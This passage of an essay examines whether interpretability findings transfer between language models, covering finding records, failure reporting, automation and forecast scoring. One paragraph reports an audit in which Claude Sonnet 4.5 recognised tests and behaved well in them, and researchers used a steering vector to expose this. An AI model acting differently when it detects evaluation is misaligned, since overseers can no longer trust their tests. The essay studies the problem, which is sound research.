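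This is a good answer for small models. For large ones, it is mostly a request for more training runs that researchers can study, because even careful work on Pythia-410M can't show how much a 70-billion-parameter model varies between seeds. Cost is only part of the obstacle. Madaan and colleagues had already trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, which other researchers could study now if they were public.

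### A record for one finding

A shared format would make it easier to combine results from different teams. The record below describes Trott's result for the 1-back heads of Pythia-14M in a format invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Some heads give much of their attention to the preceding token |
| Models | The nine extra seeds of Pythia-14M (six layers of four heads, standard Pile) |
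| Checkpoints | Steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then 1,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000 |
| Method and settings | Average attention to the preceding token, $R_h$; highest head per model; no fixed cut-off for a 1-back head |
| Inputs | Ten English stories of about 1,000 words, one sentence at a time |
| Measured effect | Highest $R_h$ starts to climb at around step 1,000; values in plots only |
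| Controls | A second attention measure, and each story separately; no removal of heads |
| Function | Attention pattern only; effect on predictions unknown |
| Development | Similar timing in all nine seeds, but no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 50,000 |
| Position | Layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed; positional results change with the second measure |
| Relations | No test |
| Configuration | No test |
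| Variation over repeats | Trajectories of same-size seeds correlate at 0.99 on average; similar curves for all ten stories |
| Models tested without success | None reported |
| Claimed reference class | Seeds of Pythia with 14 to 410 million parameters |

Three of the five axes have little or no evidence, which is easy to miss in a paper that reports striking regularity.

The record of a finding needs to include the settings used. Trott's plot for Pythia-14M marks the level three standard deviations from each seed's average. Suppose another team used this level as a cut-off and counted the heads above it as 1-back heads. At most 10% of any set of numbers can be three standard deviations above their average, so the team could find at most two 1-back heads among Pythia-14M's 24 heads, but up to 38 among Pythia-410M's 384. If the record left out the cut-off, a later reader might mistake a difference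 in these counts for an effect of model size.

### Two queries and the missing failures

With enough records, a researcher could look up which models have been checked for 1-back heads and after how many tokens the heads formed. Sorting the results by training data would show whether the 2-billion-token mark is specific to Pythia. The researcher could also look up how often the layer stayed the same for findings tested in at least five seeds of a recipe. Someone with a single seed could use that rate to judge how far to trust a layer number.

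Both answers would be wrong if researchers left out most of their failures. Suppose 20 teams look for a type of head in 20 unrelated models, and 12 find it. If the collection includes all 12 successes but only two of the eight failures, the first query will give 86% as the share of models with the head, when the true share is 60%.

The second query can give a misleading answer if teams leave out failed searches. For example, a head might form in layer 3 in six seeds and in layer 4 in four others. A team that searches only layer 3 and drops the seeds where it finds nothing will record six seeds that all agree. The record should therefore state which seeds and layers the team searched, as well as what it found. When a search fails, the record should also include evidence that the method works, such as the same search finding the head in a model known to have it.

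Some researchers do publish failures. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for attention-head circuits for four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters or fewer. Xu compared each circuit with ten random sets of heads. The method worked across the three training pipelines, but the circuits it identified were not consistent across models. A collection could store this as 12 records, one for each task in each model. Someone who later found one of these circuits in a fourth model would then see that it had failed to recur in other models.

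### A comparison with cell atlases

Biologists who build cell-type atlases measure which genes are active in large numbers of individual cells, and store the readings with the donor, the tissue and the method. They face the same counting problem, since 10,000 cells from one donor are weak evidence about people in general. One advantage they have is that genes have the same names in every donor, whereas head 2 of layer 4 has no fixed counterpart in another seed. Another is that they measure thousands of genes at once, so an inactive gene is recorded as a low reading (although a low reading can also mean that the method missed the gene). Interpretability could gain something similar if developers published a fixed list of standard scores, such as $R_h$, for every head at every checkpoint. A model without 1-back heads would then appear in the data as a row of low scores, even if nobody published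 a paper about their absence.

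## Is a framework needed if every model can be interpreted afresh?

If developers published standard scores for every head of every model, researchers could look up many facts about a model instead of extrapolating from another one. Some people go further and doubt that interpretability needs a theory of which findings generalise. They argue that only a few models matter, that automation will make extrapolation unnecessary, that mechanisms are the wrong thing to generalise about, or that researchers should judge methods only by their usefulness.

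### Only a few models matter

Most people who use language models use the products of a handful of companies, so someone worried about those products could study each one separately and ignore other models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes one such case, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers made a steering vector for this awareness from one contrasting pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The audit would have been just as useful if the vector had worked in no other model.

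Auditing a single product also involves generalisation. This is a better reply than Trott's, that interpretability mostly aims at general claims, which won't persuade anyone who only wants to audit one product. Google DeepMind values the Sonnet work partly as evidence about which methods will work on more capable future models. Developers also keep updating their products, and Duan's results show that a probe can become unreliable after a single round of fine-tuning. Someone who studies one product for a year may have to decide several times whether earlier findings still apply.

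### Automating the search

If software could find the circuits in any new model within hours, researchers would have less reason to guess what the model contains. The argument is strong as far as computation goes. Measuring the exact effect of every edge takes one run of the model per edge, so a model with 30,000 edges would need about 30,000 runs for each prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explain in *MIB* that *attribution patching* approximates all these effects in a small number of runs, however many edges the model has.

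Agents built on language models can also design their own experiments and revise their hypotheses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared such a system with human researchers on six published circuit analyses, and the system at first appeared competitive. But the outputs of these systems can vary substantially between runs, and the correct explanation is often unknown, which makes them hard to check. An agent may also reproduce a published circuit from memory instead of working it out. More capable agents may be more consistent, but they won't provide the known explanations needed to check their outputs, and they may have memorised more papers.

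Automatic scores are not a safe substitute for those answers. One common score measures how well a written description predicts when a feature fires. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite evidence that such scores can be high even for random structure. They add that interventions provide stronger evidence but require many experiments and people to label the results.

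Automated interpretation also needs access to the model's activations, which most companies do not give to outsiders. It cannot be run on a model that does not exist yet, so a developer choosing between two training recipes has to predict what each will produce or pay to train both.

Even if all these obstacles disappeared and an automated search produced a circuit for every public model, researchers would still need a standard for judging whether two circuits were the same. Suppose the circuits from two models shared 40% of their edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found about that much overlap between repeated searches of a single model, Pythia-1.4B, so the two circuits could easily be equivalent. Running more searches would measure the overlap more precisely, but it wouldn't provide the standard.

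Knowledge of similar models also helps to interpret an automated result. Suppose a search detects a type of head in 90% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. If 80% of similar models have the head, a positive result is correct 97% of the time. If only 10% have it, half of positive results are wrong. Deciding which models count as similar is the problem of reference classes again, so automation makes extrapolation easier to check but doesn't remove the need for it.

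### Are mechanisms the wrong level?

In the AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule in the air. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, with its terabytes of weights, into a paragraph. A short explanation would leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks lie. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers needed months to find the components that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model uses for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

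Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "operate at the level of most invariances". This is an argument against basing general claims on circuits, but not against a theory of generalisability, because researchers who follow Gell-Mann's advice have to find out what stays the same across models.

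The evidence only partly supports this position. The algorithm for indirect object identification stayed fairly stable in Pythia while individual attention heads changed roles, and researchers have transferred refusal directions between model families. But directions from one Pythia seed do not work in another unless they are mapped across, while heads that attend to the preceding token appear at similar points in training in every seed. A higher-level description therefore does not always generalise better. The objection about rare cases also applies to representations, because a single direction for honesty is a very short summary of how a model handles the truth.

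### Judging methods by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are concrete problems that stand in for a larger aim. One such task is to uncover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. The team changed its approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which occupied it for much of 2024. It judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations with few features, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from testing predictions. One was that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false.

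A theory of generalisability could fail in the same way, by producing ever finer categories that help nobody. But usefulness on a proxy task doesn't remove the need to generalise. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if the method has found something that also matters outside it. Google DeepMind raises a similar worry, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and so would score perfectly on a benchmark of them but miss strategic deception.

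The team also relies on a view about generalisation when choosing what to study. It holds research on toy models and GPT-2 Small to a higher standard because these models are so far from current ones that their quirks may not generalise. That may be right for many findings, though induction heads are one exception, and researchers can test this claim about reference classes.

### What would a theory add?

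Trott gives two reasons why a theory would be valuable even if automation were complete. First, it would describe how two models are alike, which researchers want to know for its own sake, and having such a theory would be a sign of progress in the field. Second, automation would produce a huge amount of data about individual models, and researchers would need a vocabulary to describe where the models agree.

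The second reason is stronger than it sounds because researchers already use the same words for different things. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, researchers might write that a layer "encodes" a concept when a probe has shown only that the concept can be read from it. A database of such claims would not distinguish between concepts that are only readable and concepts that the model uses.

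However, researchers could collect standard scores and group similar models before settling on a vocabulary. Trott's five axes describe how mechanisms can correspond, but not which ones will. He comes closer to a prediction when he suggests that mechanisms might generalise if they work on tokens, the units the model processes, rather than on categories people defined beforehand, and if they help predict the next token. Such mechanisms may also extend to more abstract patterns. Induction heads fit this description well. Noun-phrase heads fit it less well because the noun phrase is a category from grammar, so on this view they should recur less reliably.

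A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that planning research around its impact steers people away from basic science, since Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world. This is a fair reason not to demand immediate uses from a theory, but it applies equally to empty theories and good ones, which could be distinguished by testing their predictions.

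Predicting which findings will transfer matters most in the middle possibility that Olah and colleagues described, where "some lessons transfer between models but others need to be learned from scratch." If everything transferred, one careful study of one model would be enough, and if nothing did, a theory would be of little use because every model would have to be studied afresh. Most of the evidence from seeds, checkpoints, versions and families fits the middle case.

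### Better methods or better predictions?

A field can progress by improving its methods or by learning more general facts, and a benchmark for one may say little about the other. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to test whether new interpretability methods are real improvements. One of its two tracks scores methods for finding circuits. If $m$ measures how strongly a model prefers one answer to another, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in the full network $N$ is

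$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the whole network. Each method has to find circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, so that a lucky choice of size can't decide the result. If $C_k$ is the circuit containing a share $k$ of the edges, one of the scores is

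$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

and lower is better. On indirect object identification, the best method overall, a refined form of attribution patching, scored between 0.00 and 0.04 in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Random circuits scored about 0.7. Measuring every edge exactly scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen, perhaps because it was so slow that the researchers used fewer prompts. Someone who had tested only GPT-2 would have chosen the wrong method for Qwen.

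Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that the field has made real progress is convincing for methods, but MIB scores each circuit in the model it came from. The private test set for indirect object identification contains new names and objects but no new models. A method could get a perfect score in both GPT-2 and Llama without showing whether the GPT-2 circuit was any guide to the Llama one. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds that existing circuit benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, but few test whether it can explain what the circuit's parts do.

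MIB's other track comes closer to general knowledge because it tests one proposed algorithm in several models. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. The researchers transferred the position information from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm predicts. With one method, at the best layer, it did so in 96% of cases in Gemma, 93% in Llama and 96% in Qwen. The same method was much worse at finding the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, scoring 66% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, the latter no better than chance. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, which may explain part of the difference. With a good theory, researchers could predict such a difference before running the test.

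### Forecasting ten models

Some researchers already make predictions of this kind. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that models are similar in the layers before they settle on an answer (a CKA of 0.875) and dissimilar afterwards (0.274). It predicts that findings about induction heads and factual recall should generalise across architectures, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers are unlikely to. It also warns that findings from models with standard attention may not carry over to newer ones in which several heads share keys and values. The prediction about induction heads is safe, but the others are riskier, and CKA is a weak basis for claims about circuits. The predictions are hard to score because "should" and "unlikely" could mean many probabilities.

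Numerical forecasts solve that problem. In the following invented example, a team has found noun-phrase heads in Pythia-14M and forecasts whether ten other models have them. The team fixes the test beforehand. A model passes if removing its noun-phrase heads lowers its accuracy on noun phrases by at least 10 points more than removing random heads does. If $p_i$ is the forecast probability for model $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails, the *Brier score* of the forecasts is

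$$B=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives 0.25.

| Invented models | Forecast for each | Passes | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other seeds of Pythia-14M | 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 0.03 |
| Two larger Pythia models | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0.68 |
| Three English models from other families | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Two models trained only on Japanese | 0.2 | 0 of 2 | 0.08 |

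The errors add up to 1.54, so the Brier score is 0.154. Suppose similar findings held in 60% of the models researchers had tested before. A forecaster who knew only this base rate would predict 0.6 for every model and score 0.24, so the team did better.

A tougher comparison is a forecast based only on whether each model has the same recipe. If earlier findings held in 80% of models with the same recipe and 40% of others, the forecast would be 0.8 for the five Pythia models and 0.4 for the rest, and it would score 0.20. Most people could make that forecast without a theory, so the team's theory should get credit only for the improvement from 0.20 to 0.154.

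Ten models are too few to establish such an improvement. If one of the three other seeds had failed, the team would have scored 0.234 and both simpler forecasts would have scored 0.26. A serious test would need many more models, most of them unrelated, and would need to cover several kinds of finding.

If a share $q$ of findings hold, forecasting $q$ every time scores $q(1-q)$ on average. This is 0.25 if half of them hold but only about 0.05 if 95% do, so a theory has the most room to improve on the base rate when about half of findings transfer. Forecasts about models that nobody has tested are also useful because an agent can't get them right by remembering a published result. They would also meet Google DeepMind's standard for research aimed at understanding, since the team accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task.

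Better predictions still depend on better methods, because a faulty search can make a correct forecast look wrong. If the search is wrong about one model in ten, even a forecaster who knew the truth about every model would score about 0.1 on average instead of a perfect 0.
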